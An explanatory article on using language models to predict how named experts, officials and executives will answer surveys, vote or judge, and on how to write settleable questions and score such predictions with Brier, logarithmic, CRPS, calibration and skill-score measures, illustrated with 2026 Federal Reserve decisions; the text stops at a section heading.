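# Using AI to predict how experts and executives will respond to events, and how to score the predictions

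## What is predicted when an AI system predicts a person's response

Response prediction is the use of an AI system to state in advance how a particular person or group will answer a survey, vote, speak or judge. The people are usually specialists or decision-makers, such as central bankers, finance chiefs and risk analysts. The answer, vote, statement or decision that the system tries to match is the target response. Response prediction is similar to ordinary forecasting of events, such as a recession or a court ruling, but it is scored against the target response. For example, a prediction of what an economist will say about inflation is right if it matches what the economist says, even if the economist turns out to be mistaken.

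Bond traders want to know how a central banker will vote before the meeting, companies want to know what their customers value, and social scientists want to try out a survey before they pay people to take it. Asking people directly is slow and expensive because someone has to recruit a panel and wait for replies, and specialists charge for their time. On some questions, the only relevant people are a dozen officials who will not answer. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes how researchers have begun using AI systems as a low-cost proxy for human samples. Madden would use them to test questionnaires and to identify where scarce human answers are most worth collecting, and would keep human data as the standard.

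### One vote and three questions

On 14 October 2026 the US Labor Department reported that consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent in the year to September. Economists had forecast 3.6 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. inflation accelerates to 3.7 pct in September as gasoline prices surge* (2026). Two weeks later the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank, met to decide whether to raise its benchmark rate. A forecaster could have asked what the committee would do, what it ought to do, or how Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, would vote.

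Each question had a different answer. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the committee voted ten to two to hold the rate at 3.75 to 4 percent. Observers had widely expected the hold, but Aubrey Woessner, an economist at the Indeed Hiring Lab, found it "a bit hard to square" with the Fed's pledge to restore price stability. Cook voted for a rise, her first dissent since she joined the board in 2022. Laura Ullrich, also at the Hiring Lab, found Cook's dissent more surprising than that of Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed.

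A system that predicted "hold" for every member would have been right about the event and ten of the twelve voters, but wrong about the two who made the news. If a system had instead worked out the best policy and concluded that worsening inflation called for a higher rate, it would have been right about Cook but wrong about nearly everyone else. Cook's record also left her vote uncertain. *Fed's Cook ready to hike rates 'if necessary'* (Campbell, 2026) reported in August that she thought inflation was too high but had voted to hold in July to give recent trends more time to play out.

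Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who writes on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, describes a tension between idealised and realistic simulation. People who let an AI agent negotiate or manage money for them want it to be more rational than they are, while a company that studies its customers wants the simulation to keep their biases. Hullman considers idealised behaviour cleaner to study because researchers have a better sense of what they are looking for, though older models of rational choice already describe much of it.

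Predicting people's responses requires realistic answers, including their mistakes, which puts a well-informed system at a disadvantage. Madden cites 2023 experiments by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants' answers clustered too tightly and were consistently closer to the truth than real people's answers, an effect the researchers named "hyper-accuracy distortion". If a pollster wants to know what shoppers believe the inflation rate is, the system should predict the shoppers' estimates, even when they differ from the official figure.

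### Models, personas and cutoffs

The systems are language models, programs that learn which words tend to follow others from a very large body of text. They write by continuing the text they receive, which is called the prompt. To simulate someone, a researcher puts a description of a person, called a persona, into the prompt with an instruction to answer as that person would. A digital twin is a persona meant to match a specific real person, usually built using that person's own record.

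According to Madden, a model given the persona of a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer imitates what such a person might say, based on traces in its training text, rather than sampling from the population of farmers. If so, the method should work best for people who have left many such traces. A Fed governor leaves years of speeches and votes, while the finance chief of a mid-sized manufacturer may leave almost nothing.

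Two dates matter in any test of such a system. The training cutoff is the date when the model's training text ends. The information cutoff is the last date from which the system may use information for a given prediction. For a prediction of Cook's vote made on the eve of the October meeting, the information cutoff is 26 October 2026. The system may use the September inflation figure and Cook's remarks in August, but not the minutes of the meeting, which the Fed published three weeks afterwards.

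Researchers can control the information cutoff through what they put in the prompt, but the training cutoff comes with the model. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 gather research from the web in late October 2025. They later gave that research to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out near the end of the year, with a prompt that gave the research date as the current date. A false date does not remove any later events from a model's training text. Leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches the model before it predicts, by this or any other route, and it can make a poor predictor look excellent.

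### Four kinds of target response

A survey answer has the simplest record, a completed questionnaire whose wording and answer options were fixed before anyone replied. The main problem is non-response, because when a finance chief ignores the survey, there is no answer to compare with the prediction. If finance chiefs at struggling firms ignore it more often than others, the published average will be skewed toward healthier firms, and an accurate simulation of all finance chiefs won't match it. Many surveys also publish only averages, which can't be used to score a prediction about one person.

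Votes and decisions are attractive to forecasters because they usually leave an official record with a name and a date, but a vote is only a coarse summary of a person's view. According to *Fed minutes* (Rugaber, 2026), "some" policymakers supported a rate rise in October, yet only two dissented. Nineteen officials take part in the meetings, but only twelve vote. The other supporters may have had no vote, or may have preferred a rise but voted with the majority, and the tally doesn't show which. If predictions are scored against the vote, a correct prediction that a member favoured a rise could therefore be marked wrong.

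Public statements are recorded in transcripts, but speakers choose their words for effect. On 3 September 2026 Fed governor Christopher Waller said of that month's interest-rate decision, "if inflation comes in hot, I would consider a rate hike". Stock prices rose and bond yields fell in response (Rugaber, 2026, *Will Federal Reserve hike rates later this month?*). An official whose remarks move markets has reasons besides informing the public to make or withhold them. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has tried to cut back on such signals because he thinks they limit the bank's flexibility, and uncertainty before meetings has grown. Waller's wording is also imprecise, since he attached no number to "hot" and could "consider" a hike and then vote against it.

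The remaining kind of response is a considered judgment, such as a specialist's estimate of a risk, and its record is the written, dated estimate. After the October meeting, Ullrich called the probability of a December rise "very, very high". If a system had predicted that Ullrich would say 85 percent, nobody could have marked the prediction right or wrong, because Ullrich gave no figure. Private information can also make both judgments and decisions harder to predict. Hammack's dissent did not surprise Ullrich, who had heard Hammack explain her views at a conference in Cleveland two weeks earlier. A system without a record of that talk lacked the same evidence. Even when no event will ever settle whether an expert's judgment was right, it is still possible to check whether the system predicted that judgment correctly.

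### Writing a question that a record can settle

To be usable, a question like "How will executives react?" needs to specify which executives, what they are reacting to, what form the reaction takes, the date, the source that will settle the question and the rule for reading that source. It also needs to state when the question will be annulled (cancelled without a score). The table applies these requirements to the Fed's meeting of 8–9 December 2026, with invented examples for the survey, the company and the analyst.

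| Target response | Question | Source | Rule for settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | What price rise for their own firm over the next 12 months will finance chiefs report in the first quarterly survey after 9 December? | The survey's published results | Take the published median. Annul if no results appear by 31 March 2027. |
| Vote | Will Christopher Waller dissent on 9 December in favour of a higher rate than the committee adopts? | The Fed's statement of that day | Yes if the statement lists him as preferring a higher range; otherwise no. Annul if he does not vote. |
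| Public words | Will the company's finance chief mention "borrowing costs" or "interest rates" on its first earnings call after 9 December? | The full transcript | Yes if either phrase occurs in the finance chief's own remarks. Annul if the company holds no call by 31 March 2027. |
| Considered judgment | What probability will the analyst give on 15 December of a US recession starting in 2027? | The analyst's written reply | Take the number as written, or the midpoint of a range. Annul if the reply contains no number. |

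Making a question more precise can make its answer less informative. It is easy to check whether a finance chief says the phrase "borrowing costs", but that may be weak evidence of how the company will respond to more expensive credit. The person who writes the question has to decide how much of the original interest to give up for a clear answer, and the loss can be large for questions about public statements.

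### Automatic writing and settling

Work of this kind is tedious by hand, and a fair test needs many questions, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70 percent forecast should have been 60 percent. Bosse and colleagues, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, therefore automated the work. They started from 2,500 "seeds", mostly news articles, with some revenue forecasts for large US companies. Language models with web access turned these into 14,073 "proto-questions", whose general meaning was clear but whose wording was too loose to settle. Another model added exact criteria to each. Other models then graded the questions for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could settle them, and the researchers kept only those with the top grade on all three. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, with outcomes due between October and December 2025.

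The team settled the questions in January 2026 using three copies of Gemini 3 Pro with web access, and used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 where the three disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 questions by hand and found four errors. Three of the 100 should have been annulled, and the automatic system had identified one of them. From this sample, the team estimates that about 96 percent of the questions were sound and that the system settled about 95 percent correctly. Settling a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance. At that rate, the full set would take roughly 325 hours.

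The team also concludes that its questions were sounder than those on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions and about 8 percent are annulled, but the evidence for this is thin. Only 100 of the system's questions were checked, so its own annulment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.4 percent, a range that includes the Metaculus figure. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions accepted about three quarters, dismissed 17 percent as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8 percent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The questions did separate stronger models from weaker ones, with Gemini 3 Pro forecasting them better than GPT-5, and GPT-5 better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may also settle questions more reliably.

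The system's typical failures matter more for response prediction than its averages do. Models had trouble confirming that something had *not* happened when the event was too obscure for the press to report, and they had trouble with databases that require a search form. Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept search snippets without checking them. Most of the 1,499 questions were about the acts of institutions and other public events, and few were about what a named individual would say. Predictions about individuals often require confirming that something did not happen, because "she did not mention it" is a common outcome. A reader can confirm this from a complete transcript or a full list of votes, but not from a search of news coverage.

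*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes another method, in which a model reads a news article and writes questions, each with a resolution date and criteria, that the article answers in one to three words. Nobody has to wait for the answers because the article already contains them. The forecasting model must have a training cutoff earlier than the article and no access to it.

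### Conditional questions

Many users want to know how a person would respond *if* something happened, such as how a governor would vote if inflation beat the forecast. A conditional question like this needs two settlement rules, one for the condition and one for the response. Waller's remark in September had neither. *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates* (Mueller, 2026) reported that the committee raised the rate on 16 September by a unanimous vote, which settles how Waller voted but not whether the inflation report released between his remark and the vote was "hot".

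Two months later, Waller was more specific. Before the October inflation report, he said he would consider pressing for a half-point rise if consumer prices rose by "around 0.3" percent in the month, according to *Inflation Rate Flirts With 4% as Prices Keep Climbing* (Rainey, 2026). Even a number may leave a condition unclear. *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026) gives a rise of 0.4 percent in overall prices and 0.3 percent in core prices, which leave out food and energy. The core figure fits the condition. The overall figure fits if "around 0.3" means "at least 0.3", but arguably fails if it means a narrow band. On 18 November, Waller said the Fed probably did need a half-point rise in December unless it clearly signalled another increase for January, according to Inquisitr's *Christopher Waller says Fed needs January signal or half-point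 hike* (2026). This added a new condition, and the meeting that would test it had not taken place by 5 December.

If a question's condition never occurs, there is no response to compare with the prediction, so the scorer should annul the question. Rare conditions therefore yield few scores. If a hundred questions each have a condition with a one-in-ten chance of occurring, only about ten can be scored, and the other predictions can't be tested directly. Asking about every branch partly solves this. For instance, a user can ask how Waller will vote if core inflation is 0.3 percent or more and how he will vote if it is less. As long as the figure is published and he votes, one of the two predictions can be scored. The other stays untested, so the difference between the two answers, which is often what the user wanted, remains unverified for that person on that occasion.

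Bosse and colleagues name conditional questions as perhaps the most promising extension of their system. One of their published examples already asks whether at least three US states would pay to keep national parks open if the federal government shut down between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A shutdown had begun on 1 October, so the criteria had to make clear whether one already under way would count. Language models may do well at filling in missing survey answers, where similar people have answered similar questions, but Hullman sees no reason to expect the same for conditional questions when the scenario is new and nobody has yet observed how people behave in it.

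## Scoring a predicted response

Once a record shows how the person responded, the scorer can compare the prediction with that response. If a system names only the most likely answer, the scorer can only mark it right or wrong, but probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that a governor votes to hold interest rates, also let the scorer distinguish a cautious miss from a confident one. Most of the scoring formulas come from weather forecasting, and they work the same way for rain, a central banker's vote or an expert's written estimate.

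### Votes and yes-or-no outcomes

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better. If a vote has several options, the scorer adds up the squared differences over all of them:

Multi-category Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

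This version runs from 0 to 2 rather than 0 to 1, so Brier scores from two studies can be compared only if both used the same version.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln p(actual outcome)

Suppose a system forecasts a 70 percent chance that a committee holds its interest rate, 28 percent that it cuts and 2 percent that it hikes, and the committee cuts. The two scores are:

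Brier: (0.70 − 0)² + (0.28 − 1)² + (0.02 − 0)² = 0.49 + 0.5184 + 0.0004 ≈ 1.01

Logarithmic: −ln 0.28 ≈ 1.27

A forecaster with no opinion, who gave each option a probability of one third, would have scored 0.67 and 1.10, better than the system did on this occasion. If the committee had held, the system would have scored 0.17 and 0.36.

The two rules differ most in how they treat outcomes that the forecaster thought nearly impossible. If the committee had hiked, the system's 2 percent would have given a Brier score of 1.53 and a logarithmic score of 3.91. If the system had given a hike only 0.1 percent and moved the rest to "hold", the Brier score would have risen only slightly, to 1.59, but the logarithmic score would have risen to 6.91. The logarithmic score is infinite when an outcome given zero probability happens. This is a practical problem for simulations. If a researcher runs a persona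 twenty times and it votes to hold every time, the implied probability of a cut is zero, and a single vote to cut would make the average score infinite over any number of meetings. Researchers who want to use the logarithmic score need to set a minimum probability in advance.

### Why an honest probability scores best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this idea, in 1956.

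The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)², and otherwise the score is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gives the best expected score. The last term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty itself and does not depend on the report, so no forecaster can avoid it.

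The plain distance between p and y, used as a score, lacks this property. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p, so a forecaster who believed the probability was 70 percent would get the best expected score by reporting 100 percent.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The scorer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results, based on the kind of mistake that matters to the user.

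### Ordered options and numerical answers

The Brier and logarithmic scores ignore the order of the options. Compare the forecast above with one that gives 28 percent to a cut, 2 percent to a hold and 70 percent to a hike. If the committee cuts, both get exactly the same Brier and logarithmic scores, although the second forecaster expected a move in the wrong direction. The ranked probability score, which *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes as a generalisation of the Brier score, corrects this by comparing running totals:

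Ranked probability score = Σₖ (Pₖ − Yₖ)²

Here Pₖ is the predicted probability of option k or below, and Yₖ is 1 if the outcome was option k or below and 0 otherwise. With the options ordered cut, hold, hike, the first forecast has running totals of 0.28, 0.98 and 1, and scores 0.52. The second has running totals of 0.28, 0.30 and 1, and scores 1.01. This is the natural score for survey items with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

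For numerical answers, such as a finance chief's expected price rise, the same idea leads to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is the Brier score for the question "is the answer x or less?", added up over every possible x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the predicted probability that the answer is x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the real answer y is x or less. Simulations usually produce a handful of answers rather than a smooth curve. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give the version for m simulated answers x₁ to xₘ:

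CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the average distance from the simulated answers to the real one. The second rewards spread among the simulated answers. The result is in the units of the answer, and with a single simulated answer it equals the absolute error.

Suppose a person answers 70 to a question on a scale from 0 to 100. One system's simulated answers are 50, 55 and 60, which are an average of 15 away from 70. Subtracting the credit for spread, 2.2, gives a CRPS of about 12.8. Another system's answers are 40, 60 and 80. Their average distance is larger, at 16.7, but the credit is 8.9, so the CRPS is only about 7.8. The first system was overconfident, since its whole range missed the person's answer.

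Part of the gap exists because the second system's answers centre on 60 rather than 55. If the first system had kept its centre but spread its answers out to 35, 55 and 75, it would have scored 9.4, so overconfidence accounts for about 3.3 of the 5 points. A wider spread scores worse, however, when the centre is right. If the real answer had been 60, then 40, 60 and 80 would have scored 4.4, against 1.1 for 55, 60 and 65.

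To use a logarithmic score for numerical answers, the researcher has to estimate a smooth probability curve from the simulated answers. Jordan and colleagues warn that the score can depend heavily on how the curve is smoothed when the real answer falls at the edge of the simulated range. Simulated people tend to agree too much, so real answers will often fall there, which makes the CRPS the safer choice.

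### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. To check this, the scorer sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and compares the average forecast in each bin with how often the event occurred. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, and overconfidence produces a line flatter than the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

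ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − cₖ|

In this formula, nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k, N is the total, cₖ is the average forecast in the bin, and fₖ is the share of those events that occurred.

A low ECE does not show that the forecasts are useful. If governors dissent in a tenth of all votes, a system that gives every governor a 10 percent chance of dissenting at every meeting has perfect calibration and no power to tell one governor from another. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) explains that any proper score splits into parts that separate these qualities. For the Brier score:

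Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the system separates cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) shows why the split matters. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the team built a simulation of every participant. The version revised in November 2026 uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For 200 of the participants, the model assigned a probability to each possible answer to questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. Simulations that had only demographic facts such as age and race were almost perfectly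 calibrated, with a reliability term of 0.0001. Simulations that also had the interview and other survey answers were slightly less well calibrated, at 0.0014, but their resolution was 0.102, compared with 0.062 for the demographic simulations, and they were far better forecasters overall.

A model can be better calibrated than a market but less accurate. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on whether particular words would occur in company earnings calls between April and December 2025. The model started from the price in a betting market and revised it using company news and the previous call. Its ECE was better than the market's (0.051 against 0.065), but its Brier score was worse (0.147 against 0.140). The difference in ECE is small relative to chance variation. If the 856 forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins, each would hold about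 86, and luck alone would typically move the observed frequency in a middle bin by about five percentage points. Researchers can often correct poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the probabilities, but rescaling can't add resolution.

### Matching a group without matching its members

Many studies of simulated respondents compare the share of real people who gave each answer with the share of simulated people who did. That is the right test if the user wants a survey average, but it can't show that the system predicted any particular person's answer. An invented example with four finance chiefs shows why. The numbers are the price rises they expect, in percent.

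| Finance chief | Real answer | Simulated answer | Same simulated answers, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Both simulated columns contain one 2, one 3, one 5 and one 8. Any distance between distributions depends only on these counts, so it is zero for both columns. For individuals, shuffling raises the average error from 0 to 3 points and lowers the correlation from 1 to about zero. The shuffled predictions are worse than predicting the group's average of 4.5 for everyone, which gives an average error of 2. A researcher can also test for individual skill by randomly reassigning the simulated answers many times. If the real pairing scores no better than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence of individual skill.

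According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), most market research with language models gives the model a few demographic facts and compares totals, which doesn't measure how well a simulation matches a particular person. Individual scores can also mislead if generic answers already do well. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins with rich data about each individual had an average individual accuracy of 0.748. Personas with only demographic facts reached 0.746, and a model with no information about the person reached 0.734. Nearly all of the twins' accuracy therefore came from knowing how people in general answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes that when a model predicts personality scores from people's writing, low average error doesn't by itself show that it is predicting the individual.

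Park and colleagues test this more directly by checking whether a simulation agrees more with the person it simulates or with a generic simulation that has no personal information. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic one 75 percent of the time and the real person 61 percent. Those based on interviews and surveys matched the generic one 64 percent of the time and the real person 73 percent. This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 was using its information about each person, at least for ordinary social attitudes.

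### What correlation leaves out

Correlation does test predictions for individuals, because it rises when people with higher real answers also have higher predicted ones. But it ignores bias and scale. If three economists expect inflation of 2, 3 and 4 percent, predictions of 12, 13 and 14 percent correlate perfectly with their answers, and so do predictions of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 percent. The first set is ten points too high, and the second shows only a tenth of the real disagreement.

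Researchers use "R-squared" for two different measures. Some square the correlation, which ignores whether predictions are consistently too high or too low. Others compute 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the real answers from their mean, which penalizes that bias. If the real answers are 2, 3 and 4, predictions of 12, 13 and 14 score 1 on the first measure and −149 on the second. A study that reports "R-squared" should therefore give the formula.

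Park and colleagues' demographic simulations had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' scores on five personality traits, but their average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample mean for everybody. The correlation was calculated across the five traits within each person, so a system can achieve a high correlation by predicting higher scores on the traits where most people score highly.

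The effect was stronger in the five economic games that participants also played for real money. The interview-based simulations correlated with people's choices at 0.48 across the games, mostly because nearly everyone gives more in certain games. Within each game, the correlation measures how well the simulations predicted who gives more than whom. It averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's original choices and their own choices two weeks later.

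The dispersion ratio, which is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, shows whether the simulated answers vary too little or too much. In Park and colleagues' GSS data, it was 0.70 for simulations based on demographics and 0.87 for those based on interviews and surveys. A ratio below 1 is a fault if the user wants a realistic population, but not always if the user wants best guesses. If predictions correlate with real answers at 0.6, their squared error is lowest when their standard deviation is 0.6 times that of the real answers, because a forecaster with partial information should stay closer to the average. A conventional statistical model trained on the same participants had a ratio of 0.85. One set of simulated answers therefore can't be ideal for both purposes, and the researcher has to decide which one the score is for.

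### Baselines and skill scores

A Brier score of 0.147 means little until the reader knows what a simple rival would have scored. The skill score expresses the improvement:

Skill score = 1 − (system's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

The skill score is 1 for a perfect system, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. This form works for scores where a perfect prediction gets zero, such as the Brier score and the CRPS. *Parametric model for post-processing visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023) credits the skill score to Murphy (1973).

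The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to have skill. GPT-5.1's 856 earnings-call forecasts have a skill score of 0.41 against a forecaster who always says 50 percent and so scores 0.25. Against the market price, the same forecasts have a skill score of −0.05. A trader needs the second score to judge whether the model was worth consulting by itself. A market price is hard to beat because it combines many people's information, but few questions about individuals have a market.

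For people who answer the same question repeatedly, the obvious rival is their last answer. It costs nothing and already contains much of what makes the person distinctive, which is why any test on finance chiefs who fill in a survey every quarter should include it. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, show how strong it can be for whole populations. They express every source of predictions as the number of randomly chosen real respondents who would be equally accurate:

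Worth in respondents = V ÷ G

G is the average squared error of the predicted shares, and V is the variance of one person's answer. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, V is 0.48, so a source with a G of 0.02 is worth 0.48/0.02 = 24 respondents. The team tested language models on US polls from October and early November 2026. For 44 questions that pollsters repeated within five weeks, the earlier poll was worth 286 respondents, and models without access to it were worth between 18 and 86. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 390 when given the earlier result. The model improved on the earlier poll, but its contribution would have looked much larger without that poll as a baseline.

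For decisions, the equivalent baseline is "no change", meaning that the committee keeps its rate or the company keeps its forecast for the year. This baseline is hard to beat in calm periods but useless at the turning points that users care about most, so a researcher should report skill separately for meetings where the policy changed. When there is no earlier answer, the baseline can be the group average or the most common answer. On the GSS questions, giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time, and Park and colleagues' demographic simulations were right 60.4 percent of the time, only 1.1 percentage points more.

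The most interesting baseline is how well other people predict the response. A governor's former colleagues may predict the governor's vote better than any model, in which case a user would do better to ask them. Few studies have made this comparison. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had it compete with the author's friends at imitating the author in a text chat. The judges, who also knew the author, chose the system over the friends in 7 of 10 rounds and the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and the researchers would have needed around fifty rounds for a good chance of confirming a true rate of 70 percent. The study also tested conversational style rather than the content of answers. Its design could easily be adapted to experts by having colleagues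 and the system predict the same votes or estimates.

### People's own inconsistency

People do not always give the same answer twice, and no system can be expected to predict changes that come from inattention or a passing mood. Park and colleagues therefore had their participants repeat the survey after two weeks. They gave the same answers to the GSS questions 79.5 percent of the time. The researchers then divided each simulation's accuracy by this consistency:

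Normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ person's test-retest accuracy

Simulations that used both interviews and surveys were right 72.8 percent of the time, which gives a score of 0.92. With interviews alone, the score is 0.88 for Opus 5.5 and 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations (2026)* repeats a widely quoted figure of 85 percent for these interview-based agents.

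Normalised accuracy makes a system look better than it is, because predicting the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, already scores 0.75. A more revealing measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency the system closes. For the interviews and surveys combined, this is (72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or about two thirds. The interview alone closes half the gap, and demographic facts close about 5 percent of it.

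Test-retest consistency is not a strict ceiling either, because a person's second answer is as noisy as the first, while a prediction need not contain any noise. Suppose a person answers "yes" with probability 0.8 on any occasion. Two of the person's answers will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a system that always predicts "yes" will be right 80 percent of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68).

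For correlations there is an older remedy, Spearman's correction, which estimates what the correlation would be if neither side were noisy:

Corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(person's reliability × simulation's reliability)

Reliability here is the correlation between two rounds of answers. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the combined simulation's correlation was 0.64. The participants' reliability was 0.76, and the simulation's, from running it twice, was about 0.98. Correcting for both reliabilities raises the 0.64 to 0.74. Readers should see both the raw and corrected figures, since a user who wants to know what a person will say next week can't remove the noise from that person's answer.

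Consistency is harder to measure in experts. A central bank governor votes once at each meeting, and a second vote six weeks later reflects new data as well as any inconsistency. An analyst asked twice in a fortnight may remember the first answer and repeat it, which makes consistency look too high. Researchers may only be able to retest a small sample of experts, on questions where nothing has changed, and the resulting ceiling is then approximate.

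### Many questions about one event

Ten correct predictions about the voters at one Fed meeting are not the same as ten successes at ten meetings, because the voters have read the same inflation report and discussed it in the same room. A rough formula gives the number of independent tests that a set of related questions is worth:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of questions, m is the number about each event, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions about the same event. Kim and colleagues' 856 questions came from only 70 earnings calls, about 12 per call. If ρ were 0.1, they would give as much information as about 400 independent questions, and if it were 0.3, fewer than 200. To get error margins that account for this correlation, a researcher can resample whole events rather than single questions, as Bang and colleagues did with whole poll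 releases.

Dependence also lets forecasters game a ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of questions about US politics that all depend on an election with even odds. In the simplest case, an honest forecaster answers 50 percent to every question and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler picks a winner, answers every question with certainty as if that outcome were known, and scores 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but the gambler takes first place half the time. Honest forecasts get the best average score under a proper scoring rule, but a leaderboard ranks forecasters by the scores they happened to get. The remedy is to use many unrelated events.

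Adding more models helps little, since they tend to make the same mistakes. In Bang and colleagues' tests on older surveys, sixteen language models would together have been as informative as 207 respondents if their errors had been unrelated. The best combination was only as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best single model. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right.

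### Betting returns

Another way to score a prediction is to work out how much money it would have made. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, did this for economic statistics, which four language models estimated every hour in the weeks before their official release. The same method would work for a market on a committee's vote. On the betting site Polymarket, traders can buy contracts on ranges of values, such as inflation between two figures, and each contract pays one dollar if the published number falls in its range. Every hour, the researchers placed an imaginary dollar on the range containing the model's latest estimate. At a price of p dollars, one dollar buys 1/p contracts, so the average return over N bets is

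R = (1/N) Σ (1{range wins} ÷ p) − 1

A correct bet at 90 cents earns 11 percent, while one at 5 cents earns 1,900 percent. The return therefore measures how far the model beat the crowd, which a Brier score alone does not. On economic growth, all four models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3) made a profit, and three beat the Atlanta Fed's estimate. On consumer prices, all four trailed the Cleveland Fed and a survey of professional economists.

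These results rest on only about six data releases, because the comparison covers three statistics over two target months. GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets on the March growth figure, and one number settled all of them. Hourly betting records when a model's prediction changed, but repeated bets on the same release are not separate tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of releases. They also show that rankings can be fragile on a more conventional measure, the sum of relative errors over all sixteen statistics they tracked. Removing each model's worst event moved one version of Qwen3 from fourth place to second.

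The return also depends on the prices the model pays, not just on the quality of its forecasts. A model that is right every hour at a price of 90 cents earns 11 percent, while one that is right in only a tenth of the hours, at a price of 5 cents, doubles its money. The betting rule also ignores how the model's probabilities compare with the prices. Suppose a model gives one range a 50 percent chance when its price is 60 cents, and another a 30 percent chance when its price is 15 cents. The rule buys the first, with an expected loss of 17 percent by the model's own probabilities, although the second would be expected to double the stake. The formula leaves out trading fees, and some of the markets were small. Traders had staked a total of $69,472 on the January 2026 inflation figure. A price in such a market may reflect the views of only a few people, and beating it is a smaller achievement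 than beating a price in a market where traders have staked millions.

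## Predicting one named executive from past answers

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) tests whether a language model can use a named chief financial officer's (CFO's) past answers to a recurring survey question to predict that person's next answer. The answers come from the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs each quarter with the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The sample contains 6,075 answers from CFOs at 1,218 public companies between 2002 and 2025. The organizers never release individual answers, so these are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

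The main question asks executives to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, and the target response is that rating.

### How the researchers made each prediction

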